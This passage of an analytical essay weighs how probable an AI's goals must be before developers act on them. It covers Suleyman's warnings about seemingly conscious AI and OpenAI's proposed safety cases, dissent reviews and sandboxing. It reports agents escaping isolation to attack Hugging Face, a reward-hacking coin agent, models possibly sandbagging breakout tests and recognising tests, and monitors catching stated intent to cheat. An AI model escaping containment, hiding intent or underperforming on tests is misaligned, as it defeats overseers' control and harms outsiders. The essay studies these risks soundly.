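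These arguments do not show that every decision should rest on the probability that a system has a goal. A thermostat has a goal in the sense used here, but frustrating that goal by opening a window does not wrong the thermostat. Someone deciding what she owes a system needs the probability that it has morally relevant interests, which may be much lower than the probability that it has a goal.

### Suleyman against seeming minds

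Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries more about false attributions. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he predicts the arrival of "seemingly conscious AI". The blogger Simon Willison quotes his central worry, which is that many people will believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even citizenship. Suleyman wants companies to build assistants that don't claim to have feelings, or to want to compete or live autonomously.

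Suleyman bases this on the harm that false attributions could do, not on a test showing that the systems are unconscious. In a later newspaper article, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he calls debates about whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is what matters in the near term. If false attributions harm users and society as much as he fears, then A is large and a denial is acceptable at a higher probability.

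He has a point about the harm to people, and it is hard to dismiss given Lemoine's case and the many users who now believe their chatbots have feelings. But the harms he describes come from only one kind of attribution. Engineers who keep a model off the internet because they presume it may have dangerous goals aren't encouraging anyone to campaign for its citizenship. A large A for granting rights therefore doesn't justify a large A for decisions about containment.

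Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that studies AI welfare, objected in TechCrunch that people can worry about more than one thing at once. A company can protect users from false beliefs about a chatbot and still investigate whether the chatbot has interests. Suleyman's recommendation also has a drawback, because a model's silence about its wants is not evidence if its developers trained it to be silent. The loss would be small for feelings, since talk like LaMDA's was poor evidence to begin with, but larger if the training also made models less open about what they are trying to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

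We should not presume that a model lacks a dangerous tendency just because its developers never meant to give it one. PC Gamer quotes Suleyman as saying that seeming consciousness will arise only if someone engineers it. He also dismisses as "simplistic anthropomorphism" the fear that a system could develop deception or runaway self-improvement without anyone intending it. But nobody designed the coin agent to run past the coin, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither case involved runaway self-improvement, but both suggest that goals, at least, can arise without anyone intending them.

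### The developer's burden of proof

After that attack, OpenAI proposed that training should stop by default unless the developer can argue that continuing is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

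A safety case always applies to a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A case that a model is safe to train in a sealed environment therefore does not show that it is safe to release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before its release.

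This default prevents a developer from treating an uninformative null result as permission to continue. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises tests, and setting limits beyond which training must stop. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company wants to check the argument for continuing. Someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

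A developer can meet this burden by showing that dangerous goals would do little harm, even if she can't show that they are absent. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a commitment to explain how the developer has reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". In the threshold rule, containment lowers D, the harm from a false denial, and leaves p unchanged. If a sealed environment cuts D from 9 to 1, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and a developer may go ahead with a model that has a 16.7 per cent chance of having the goal. OpenAI reasons this way. It says that it relies more heavily on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and monitoring during training when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

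This approach depends entirely on whether the containment works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI now says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to hold very capable models. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system. If they fail, that is another null result, and someone has to estimate how likely the test was to reveal a way out if one existed, allowing for the possibility that the models were holding back.

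The threshold also depends on who sets it. The reviewers with a veto are OpenAI's own leaders. Their company loses time and money in a needless pause, while outsiders would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. Suppose a false denial does nine times as much harm as a needless pause, but the company would bear only a third of that harm. If it counted only its own losses, the company would use a threshold of 25 per cent instead of 10, and at 16.7 per cent it would continue when it should stop.

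Competition makes this worse, because a company that pauses may fall behind one that doesn't. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they leave open how anyone would enforce these limits and what role governments would play.
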